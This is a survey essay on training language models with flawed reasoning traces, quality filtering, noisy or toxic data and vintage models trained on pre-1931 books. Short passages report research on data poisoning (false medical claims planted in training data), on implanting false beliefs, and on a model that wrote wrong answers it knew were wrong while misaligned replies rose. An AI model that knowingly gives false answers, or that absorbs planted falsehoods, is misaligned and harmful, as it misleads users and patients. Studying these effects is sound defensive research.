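An argument with a wrong conclusion can still teach a good method. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong, but it shows how to work out an age from a rate of cooling. If models can learn from such arguments, a record full of wrong conclusions might teach them to reason well. Several groups have tested this by training models on reasoning traces that end in wrong answers.

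### Learning from wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had the model Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each of several thousand mathematics problems. A program sorted the solutions by whether their final answers were right, and the researchers randomly picked one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer per problem where they could. They then trained smaller models on the right-answer solutions, the wrong-answer solutions, or correct solutions written by people.

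A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 17% on 500 competition problems after training on the human solutions, 19% after the wrong-answer traces and 23% after the right-answer traces. On grade-school word problems, the wrong-answer traces led to the highest score, 40%, compared with 38% for right-answer traces and 29% for human solutions. In programming, training on wrong programs written by the larger model also led to better results than training on correct human ones. But in Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, right-answer traces led to a score of 36% and wrong-answer traces to only 16%.

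The small gaps are weak evidence because each figure is the best score a model reached at any point in training, and two percentage points on the competition test are only ten problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already solve about half of the competition problems, gained little or nothing from any of the training sets.

Wrong-answer traces can help partly because many of them are nearly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces were badly reasoned. In one problem, a student must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. There are nine ways to do this. One trace counted the same three programs three times and got nine by luck. Another divided the problem into the correct cases but miscounted two of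 them and got 15. Developers commonly keep only traces with right answers, so they would keep the first trace and discard the second, even though its reasoning was better.

The model's traces may also be easier to learn from because they resemble what the student would write itself. When Gemma-2-27B-IT reworded the human solutions without changing their content, the small student's score rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter student's rose from 30% to 37%. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since the small student did slightly worse with its own wrong-answer traces (15%) than with the human solutions. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also reports that the traces a model predicted more easily in training led to worse results on reasoning tests.

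### When errors do harm

Chandra and colleagues also asked the larger model for solutions that were wrong throughout. One problem was to find how many lemons 4 gallons of lemonade take if 32 gallons take 24 lemons. The correct answer is 3, but the model multiplied the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divided by the cube root of 4, and got 9.26.

The researchers mixed such solutions with right-answer traces. The small student's score fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. It had scored 12% before any of this training, so training only on flawed traces made it worse. The style of the flawed traces can't explain the fall, because the student could predict them about as easily as the right-answer traces. Flawed arguments can therefore teach flawed reasoning, at least when most of the training examples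 are flawed and the flaw is in the method.

Errors that spread through an argument do more damage than isolated slips. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) compares the two in traces for simple tasks such as addition. When errors did not affect later steps, a model still added perfectly until the noise level reached 0.8. When each error carried forward, noise levels above 0.5 destroyed performance on every task. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) similarly finds that models tolerate some noise in the steps but perform far worse when the steps are completely wrong. Kelvin's mistake was the more damaging kind, since everything after his assumption about heat depended on it.

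Results for ordinary wrong-answer traces vary between experiments. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points when half of the training traces led to wrong answers. But in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), Tian, Ma and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics traces that all ended in right answers and another on traces that all ended in wrong ones. Both averaged 53.5% on mathematics, but on tests of general reasoning the copy trained on wrong-answer traces scored 66.2% and the other scored 51.4%.

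Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the wrong-answer traces, many of which contain valid steps. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this explanation. Two models that graded 10,000 wrong-answer traces from each dataset judged most of the intermediate steps correct, and adding more distinct right-answer traces helped about as much as adding wrong ones. The errors, then, are probably not what helps. Some of the "wrong" traces may also have been right. When Tian and colleagues had a model classify the errors in 3,660 mathematics traces, it put 2,599 under "evaluation system", which seems to describe a problem with the grading more than with the reasoning.

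### Wrong numbers and broken logic

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a reasoning trace matter in training. They took 4,618 traces with correct answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They also trained it on the same number of traces with wrong answers. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

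| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Right answers, undamaged | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Steps put in random order | 56.1 |
| All thinking steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other right-answer traces | 44.5 |

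(The paper prints an average of 56.7% for the model without this training, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of each step hardly does. The bottom rows support the first claim. Every borrowed step came from a correct solution, yet training on sequences of such steps made the model worse than no training. The model trained on shuffled steps learned to sound like a careful reasoner without reasoning carefully. It began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

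However, "structure" here includes whether one step follows from another, which is most of what people mean by good reasoning. The experiment shows that a model can learn from arguments with wrong numbers, but not that it can learn from arguments whose steps don't follow from one another.

Training on traces that show the thinking also worked better than training on short solutions. The average fell to about 44% when the researchers used short solutions from an existing collection, although the two collections may differ in other ways. This is a bad sign for fields whose authors publish their conclusions and leave out the false starts.

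### New habits or old skills?

There are two main explanations for why flawed traces can help. The model may learn general reasoning skills from them, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking a result and abandoning a dead end, which are useful even when the content is wrong. Or it may have already learned these skills from pretraining on mostly sound text, and the traces only prompt it to use them. The second explanation would be less encouraging for an unsettled field, where the pretraining text itself is in doubt.

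The best evidence for general reasoning habits comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small models on the arithmetic game Countdown by trial and error, rewarding right answers. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60%, and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of these habits, the same training brought it level with Qwen. Examples in which every solution was wrong worked as well as correct ones, while empty traces left Llama at 30% to 35%. But the later training rewarded only right answers, which corrected any errors the wrong examples had taught, and this correction would not have been possible without an answer key.

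Other results suggest that the traces mostly bring out existing skill. Li and colleagues found that training on good traces helped about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 tries at each problem and keeping the best one. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems on one hard test even with eight tries, gained very little. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the benefit for other kinds of problems depends on how capable the model was before training.

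A model trained on wrong answers can also learn to write them while retaining the correct ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then wrote wrong answers to new questions, but in multiple-choice tests it still gave the true answers a higher probability. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. This effect was stronger the more strongly the wrong answers conflicted with what the model had already learned, so it may be weaker for disputed claims on which the model has learned no clear answer.

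Models with no pretraining can help separate the two explanations, because they have no earlier skill to bring out. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained such models to find paths through mazes. Each example contained a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm's steps, and a correct path. In one version, they swapped the logs between mazes, so each log described the wrong maze. The model trained on swapped logs solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for correct logs and 10.0% for no logs. As they swapped a larger share of the logs, accuracy fell and then recovered, which suggests that consistency mattered more than relevance.

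Neither explanation fits this result well. The models had no earlier skill, and a log of the wrong maze shows no useful way to solve the right one. However, every example ended in a correct path, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from wrong conclusions.

In a follow-up, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant, swapped traces stop working on harder problems. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed up to 15 operations. On new problems of this kind, models trained on correct traces solved 100%, those trained on swapped traces 82%, and those trained on answers alone 88%. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, models trained on correct traces still scored between 58% and 83%. The other two groups scored between 16% and 18%, barely above the 15% a model would get by always answering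 zero.

So a model trained from scratch seems to need to learn from sound steps to solve problems harder than those it has seen. Both explanations are probably partly right: flawed traces can teach a model when to check and backtrack, but it must have learned how to carry out each step from sounder text. A direct test would pretrain a model on mostly unsound arguments, then see whether good examples could still bring out good reasoning. Krestnikov's models came closest to this, but half of the solutions they learned from were correct.

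### What pretraining contributes

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked for the pretraining documents that models rely on when they reason. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each of 5 million documents changed the probability of each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics questions.

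For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematics questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though some of the answers were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents often showed a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

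A document can demonstrate a good method and still reach a false result, so models may be able to learn good reasoning even from fields with many wrong conclusions. Training text doesn't even have to make claims about the world to improve reasoning. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills.

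But Ruis and colleagues tested only simple mathematics and a small sample of the pretraining data. Documents that influenced answers to one slope question tended to influence answers to other slope questions, but mostly not to other kinds of problems. If this holds more widely, a model would learn to analyze philosophical arguments mainly from texts that analyze them well, and formulas for slopes would help little.

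### A flaw that no answer key reveals

Nearly all of these experiments used problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the flaws were mostly slips, scrambled text or deliberate nonsense. Philosophical arguments often go wrong in a less visible way. Consider this one:

1. Laws require a lawgiver.
2. Nature follows laws.
3. So nature has a lawgiver.

In the first line, "law" means a rule that somebody issued, and in the second it means a regular pattern in what happens. Each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion follows only if "law" means the same thing in both. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation.

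The lemonade solution gives the wrong number of lemons, which shows that something is wrong with it. But people do not agree on whether nature has a lawgiver, so nobody can sort arguments like this one by their conclusions. Even if the conclusion turned out to be true, the argument would still be bad, like the trace that reached nine by counting the same programs three times. Checking each part of the argument separately would not be enough either, because both premises pass.

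Similarly, on the hardest word problems, the model that Puduppully and colleagues had trained only on valid traces gave invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers. About half of those invalid traces had no faulty arithmetic or undefined symbols, but nearly all of that half used the wrong quantity in some step. A program could catch this error because it had a complete list of the quantities each step should use, but no such list exists for the word "law".

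A reader can catch the equivocation by replacing the ambiguous word with its meaning in each line. Rules that somebody issued require an issuer, and nature follows regular patterns, but nothing follows from these two claims together. This check is as general as backtracking, and a model could learn it from a philosopher whose writing demonstrates it, even if all the philosopher's conclusions are wrong. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes some newer training methods that penalize bad traces instead of discarding them, but someone still has to identify which traces are bad.

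Training a model to avoid equivocation is hard when philosophers disagree about whether an argument equivocates at all. According to one old argument, people act freely only if they could have done otherwise. If the past determines every action, nobody could have done otherwise, so nobody acts freely. Some philosophers object that "could have done otherwise" first means that people would have acted differently if they had chosen to, and then means that they might have acted differently given exactly the same past. Others reply that it has the second meaning throughout. If the objection is right, whole books build on a mistake that carries into every later step. If the reply is right, a trainer who penalized the argument would teach the model to reject good reasoning.

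## Does removing bad text from the training data help?

Developers could delete bad arguments before pretraining starts instead of penalizing them in post-training. They already use programs called quality filters to delete huge numbers of web pages. Most of these filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that somebody has chosen as good, so a mistaken page can score well if it closely resembles that text.

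### How a filter scores a page

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. Developers choose a small set of good text and train a simple classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, and the developers train on the pages with the highest scores. The score from an ideal classifier is

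g / (g + w),

where g is the page's probability in the good set and w is its probability in ordinary web text. A page that is four times as probable in the good set as on the web scores 0.8.

A page therefore scores high only if it resembles the good set and differs from most of the web. In the researchers' tests, stricter filtering usually raised models' scores on school science questions but often made the models worse at predicting the good set itself. The researchers conclude that filters help mainly by removing poor pages.

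*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, one of the best-known filtered datasets. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded sample pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier trained on those grades selected 1.3 trillion tokens from 15 trillion tokens of web text. Training on the selected text instead of the full collection raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

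The other common starting point is DCLM, from *DataComp-LM* (2024). Its good set consists of artificial chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and its filter keeps the top 10% of pages. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu models scored higher on MMLU and ARC, while the DCLM models scored higher on two tests of common sense.

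Some of the gains may come from leaked test questions. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the DCLM classifier ranks every question from MMLU and from a popular mathematics test in the top 5% of documents. If the web text already contained those questions, keeping only the top 5% would make them about 20 times as common in training.

Since the score depends on resemblance, rewriting a page can raise it without adding any information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and about 6% of the pages passed the filter only after the rewriting. Conversely, *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter built like DCLM's rejected many well-formed, informative texts, apparently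 because they were not written as questions and answers.

Accuracy seems to have little influence on a quality filter's score. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. The rebuilt filter gave news articles from factually unreliable outlets about the same scores as articles from reliable ones. Its scores for English exam essays depended far more on the topic than on the examiners' grade. Such a filter can separate a journal article from an advertisement, but it would probably give similar scores to two articles in the same journal that reach opposite conclusions.

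### When filtering stops helping

Deleting a page also deletes whatever a model could have learned from it. This loss matters more as developers get more computing power, because larger training runs can use more text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several levels of filtering. For training runs below 10²¹ arithmetic operations, keeping only the top 3% of documents worked best. The best share rose to 10% at around 10²² operations and 30% beyond 10²³.

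Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power it is best not to filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest, which used DCLM's method, kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections.

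For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on most of the filtered versions gave better results than training on the full sample. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the full sample for long enough. Scores on question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl unfiltered would overtake training on text selected by one common filter at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filtering is worthwhile for now. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample was about 1/24,000 the size of the full collection.

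These results are weak evidence about the effect of mistaken text, because most of what the filters removed was probably not mistaken. The English-language filter alone cut 72% of the sample, and other filters removed repetitive pages and pages without common English words. A page in Portuguese may be correct, and a model with enough capacity can learn from it without getting worse at English.

### Which bad text does harm?

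Random gibberish in the training data does surprisingly little harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text mixed with random tokens. When 20% of the data was random, the models' average loss on clean text, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about 1%. The words that scanning garbles in old books are a milder kind of gibberish.

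Mohri and colleagues also added web pages whose words they had shuffled. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of this text than without it. Even on a shuffled page, "France" and "Paris" appear together, so the model can learn that they are connected. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at the first token of each document. Nothing at that point indicates whether the words are in order, so the model can't treat the two kinds of page differently.

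A model can tolerate a lot of bad text if it can recognize the text as bad. Mohri and colleagues describe a well-trained model as taking a vote among the training texts most similar to the question. Gibberish hardly counts because it resembles no sensible question. But a clearly written page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France counts fully, and they expect that enough such pages would teach a model the wrong capital.

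They think Common Crawl contains few such pages, at least on school subjects. GPT-5 mini sorted pages that matched keywords from MMLU questions. It found that, on average, 2.0 pages supported the right answer to each astronomy question and 0.14 contradicted it. For questions on world religions, the averages were 5.9 and zero.

Toxic text can even be useful if developers correct for it later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The model trained on 10% 4chan posts gave more toxic replies than the one trained only on clean text, scoring 49.5 out of 100 on one test instead of 41.4. But it had also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Shifting its internal numbers slightly away from that representation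 lowered its score to 16.3, while the same shift lowered the clean-text model's score only to 36.3.

Something similar might work for bad arguments, since a model that has never seen any may be poor at recognizing them. However, people mostly agree on which posts are toxic, so Li and colleagues could find the direction in which to shift the model. In an unsettled field, researchers would first need agreed examples of sound and unsound text. Li and colleagues also found that the corrected models became more toxic again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

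Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found more harm from ordinary social media posts. They further trained the chatbot model Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 1.2 million tokens from Twitter. Before this training, the model correctly answered 77.2% of a set of harder science questions when asked to reason step by step. A copy trained on long posts that nobody had liked or shared scored 72.1%, and a copy trained on short, popular posts scored 57.2%. In most of its failures, the copy trained on popular posts answered without any reasoning.

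The popular posts had no false claim in common, but nearly all were short and seldom worked anything out, and the model seems to have learned to write the same way. Popular posts lowered the score even when the researchers did not select them for length, so brevity isn't the whole explanation. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by quality. Training on low-quality posts alone reduced the score to 67.7%, but when 20% of the text came from better posts, the model did as well as one trained only on the better posts. Pretraining on the whole web is more like training on this mixture than on low-quality text alone.

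Medical misinformation is a clearer case of consistent error. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical claims in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could make a model dangerous to patients. Their supplementary data show that specific drug names are among the rarest medical terms in the dataset. If only a few pages discuss a drug, a few false ones could presumably outnumber them, however accurate the rest of the dataset is.

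Other experiments suggest that small amounts of false text are enough to influence a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, false Facebook posts about the causes of Australian bushfires made up less than 2% of the text in a round of further training. Afterwards, the models stated in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training with neutral text, although most of the questions hadn't mentioned arson. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model's rate of belief in false facts rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

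Both experiments trained models on the false text after pretraining, and little else in that later training data contradicted it. *Believe It or Not* reports that a model usually treats a false fact as true after training on 1 to 5 million tokens of documents consistent with it, and that implausible facts need more. FineWeb-Edu is at least 260,000 times that size, so the false text could be a tiny part of a dataset and still be most of its text on one subject.

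These findings mostly fit the difference between scattered and shared errors. False medical claims all push a model toward the same wrong answer, while random tokens don't push it toward any particular one. A filter that removes gibberish therefore removes the less harmful kind of bad text and is most likely to miss well-written, consistent mistakes.

### The arithmetic for a contested field

Suppose a filter meant to remove unsound text keeps 60% of the sound texts in a contested field and 40% of the unsound ones. If the field has 1,000 texts and 200 are sound, the filter keeps 120 of the sound texts and 320 of the 800 unsound ones. The share of sound texts rises only from 20% to 27%, and the filter removes 56% of all the texts, including 80 sound ones.

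The improvement depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, as Mohri and colleagues show in a more general form. Here the filter multiplies the odds that a text is sound by 60/40, raising them from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4. The table gives the result for better and worse filters.

| Sound texts passed | Unsound texts passed | Sound share afterwards | Text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 56% |
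| 80% | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 74% |
| 40% | 60% | 14% | 44% |

Combining several weak filters would help if they made different mistakes. Of the texts that passed four independent filters of the first kind, 56% would be sound, but only 13% of all sound texts would pass. Filters that learned from the same judges would tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them would help less.

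The single weak filter is useful only for some distributions of errors. Suppose that all the sound texts give the right answer to some question. If the unsound texts are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer has 8% of the texts, and the right answer, with 20%, is the most common even without the filter. If the unsound texts all give the same wrong answer, that answer still has 73% of the texts after filtering. The filter changes which answer is most common only if the most common wrong answer starts with between 20% and 30% of the texts. At 25%, for example, filtering cuts the wrong answer from 250 texts to 100 and the right answer from 200 to 120, so the right answer becomes the most common.

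### Who decides what is sound?

Building such a filter requires examples of sound and unsound text. In mathematics, a program can check many of them. In an unsettled field, the judges would probably be recognized experts, or a language model trained on what experts have written, and both would tend to approve of texts that agree with current opinion. When current opinion is wrong, the filter resembles the one in the last row of the table and makes the record worse.

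In 1912, for example, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He pointed to matching fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades and accepted it only in the 1960s, after studies of the ocean floor produced strong new evidence.

A filter trained on the opinions of leading geologists in 1940 would probably have deleted most of the texts that defended continental drift. Some of the fossil evidence would have survived, because opponents discussed it too and often explained it by land bridges that had since sunk. The remaining texts would have paired the observations with the wrong explanation, and seldom with the right one. A model trained on them could not have detected that anything was missing. The unfiltered record at least contained Wegener's arguments,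 even if a model that followed the majority would have rejected them.

A filter could grade arguments and ignore their conclusions. It may be easier to recognize a bad argument than a true conclusion, since a reader can notice that a word has changed meaning or a calculation is wrong without knowing the answer to the larger question. Tests by Bianchi and colleagues and by Litvak showed that current models have some ability to do this.

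A filter of this kind would have kept Perry's objection to Kelvin's estimate, which was sound physics, as a careful reader could have confirmed without knowing the age of the Earth. Wegener's book is a harder case. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, and critics correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. A filter that rejected any text containing a bad argument would have deleted the whole book, including its evidence for drift. Grading each argument separately could have kept the fossil evidence and removed the proposed mechanism, but then a model would be trained on the evidence for drift without the strongest objection to it.

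Grading arguments also depends on agreement about what makes an argument bad. That is easy for a miscalculation, but grading the disputed argument about free will would again mean taking a side. False alarms also make a filter less useful. Suppose a filter caught 71% of unsound arguments, the best rate for planted errors in Litvak's test, but also flagged half of the sound ones. In the example above, removing everything it flagged would raise the sound share from 20% to only 30%.

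Developers could limit the damage from filtering by deleting only text with plain mistakes and keeping any text whose soundness is disputed, perhaps labeled as such. In philosophy, that would leave good arguments on both sides of most questions, which could teach a model how to argue carefully but not which side to prefer.

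## What do models trained only on old books make of outdated science?

The written record of old science, unlike that of philosophy, contains large shared errors that we can compare with the right answers. Several groups have made use of this by training vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. If imitation only copies a field's confusion, a model trained on the physics of 1899 should explain light as waves in the ether, an invisible substance that physicists thought filled all space, and keep doing so whatever evidence it is shown. But if the model can reason beyond its sources, it should at least sometimes notice where the old theory fails.

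Researchers have to train these models from scratch because telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1899 does not reliably remove its later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it discovered general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, by the newspaper reporter Zhang (2026), draws on an article in *Nature* to describe the proposal and the first attempts at something similar.

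*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already proposed a similar test, and a fuller design followed in 2026. Developers first hand over their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The testers give the system the problems that scientists faced at the time. If it asks for an experiment that was possible then, they supply the result. The system passes only if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

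It is hard to set the problem without giving hints. One example in the design is asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This effect is a consequence of special relativity that nobody had observed when Einstein published the theory in 1905, so the question would give away part of the answer.

Hassabis's 1911 cutoff also matters because Einstein had published the starting point of general relativity in 1907. A model with this cutoff could read his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and would mainly have to find the mathematics that follows from it.

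### Physics before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a small version of the experiment in 2026. Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then gave the model observations that classical physics could not explain and asked what they meant.

One problem was blackbody radiation, the light a hot object gives off. Classical physics predicts that this light has unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Another was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons, but the energy of each electron depends on the light's color. Einstein explained this by supposing that light comes in packets. For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

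The model mostly failed. According to Zhang, it wrote plausible physics prose that imitated old texts without connecting the phenomena. Its best-known answer was that light in the photoelectric effect breaks up into many separate pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's packets of light.

But this may be less of a discovery than it seems. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a long succession of independent pulses in the ether, which were classical disturbances and did not carry fixed amounts of energy. A model that had read Stokes, or Newton's theory that light consists of particles, could have produced the answer by applying a familiar phrase to a new case. That would still be a sensible thing to try, though well short of quantum theory.

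Hla also compared the probabilities the model gave to classical concepts and to the ones that replaced them, using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If a model gives "wave" a probability of 8% as the next word and "particle" 2%, the ratio is 4 and the log-odds are about 1.4. Log-odds of zero would mean the two words were equally likely. Machina Mirabilis gave the classical concepts higher probabilities, and the gap seemed to widen after extra training on physics texts of the period.

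We would expect this from a model that imitates its sources when those sources share an error, and it fits Krestnikov's results with consistent false rules. The effect of the extra training is more worrying, because a developer who wanted a model to be better at physics would naturally give it more physics to read.

But favoring the classical view isn't bad reasoning in itself, because in 1899 that view explained nearly everything physicists had measured. A careful physicist might have given odds of 1,000 to 1 for waves over particles, and 20 to 1 after learning about the photoelectric effect. The physicist would still favor waves, but the log-odds would have fallen from 6.9 to 3.0. The size of such a fall in a model's log-odds would be better evidence about its reasoning than which concept it prefers.

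Hla also has doubts about the partial successes. Modern models helped with the post-training, so their examples or grades may have introduced some modern physics. A model can also learn to write whatever earns a high grade, whether or not it has understood the problem. And Machina Mirabilis is very small by current standards.

### Larger vintage models

Ordinary school questions show how small. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested Hla's model, under the name GPT-1900, against their own TypewriterLM and several others. They used ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a hard part. The table gives the percentage of right answers before post-training. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

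| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the hard questions. A model that can't answer school science questions was unlikely to derive relativity, so its failure to do so is very weak evidence about what models can learn from old text.

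Part of the gap comes from the questions being in modern English. Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of commonsense questions in the style of the 1800s, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM scored about four points higher on the rewritten questions, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%, still well ahead of both.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie, the best vintage model in the table, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Comparing these two is much better than comparing unrelated models, because they differ mainly in their training data.

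The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. So a record full of outdated beliefs does not seem to prevent a model from learning elementary skills. These tests don't show whether such a model learns to judge a scientific argument.

Levine and colleagues suspect the remaining difference comes from the mix of subjects and from scanning errors. All of talkie's text began on paper, and character-recognition software garbled much of it. In a controlled experiment, training on such text was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition systems based on AI make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which is worse for a model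 meant to learn only from old books.

The researchers also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs. They showed their vintage models a few example programs in Python and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models did far worse than modern ones, though larger ones did somewhat better. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That took some grasp of reversing an operation, and no text from 1930 contained the answer.

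In April 2026 Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model that summer, at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In mid-September their website still described it as planned, so there are no results from it yet. They estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a fairer test of Hassabis's idea, though it would still be far weaker than today's best.

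### Later facts in old books

A model can't be tested on making a discovery that is already in its training text. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. *Introducing talkie* reports that the 13-billion-parameter version also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later facts can get into the training text because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and publishers add new introductions and footnotes to old ones.

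Luo and colleagues found a less obvious source of leaks in library records, which often date a journal by the year it began. A journal founded before 1913 can therefore add much later volumes to the training data. The researchers traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this kind of error.

Leaks of information from after a model's cutoff look rare in tests. Luo and colleagues tested models on 1,744 historical events that a modern model could identify. After post-training, talkie gave correct information about 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, or about nine of them, but only 53% of the events before it. Since talkie missed nearly half of the earlier events, its training text may also describe many later events that it failed to recall. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, showed no leaks, but it gave correct information about only 0.5% of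 the events before its cutoff.

A low average also doesn't rule out contamination in a test that depends on one idea. A single popular book on relativity with the wrong date could be enough to spoil the test, even if the model knows nothing about the Civil Rights Act.

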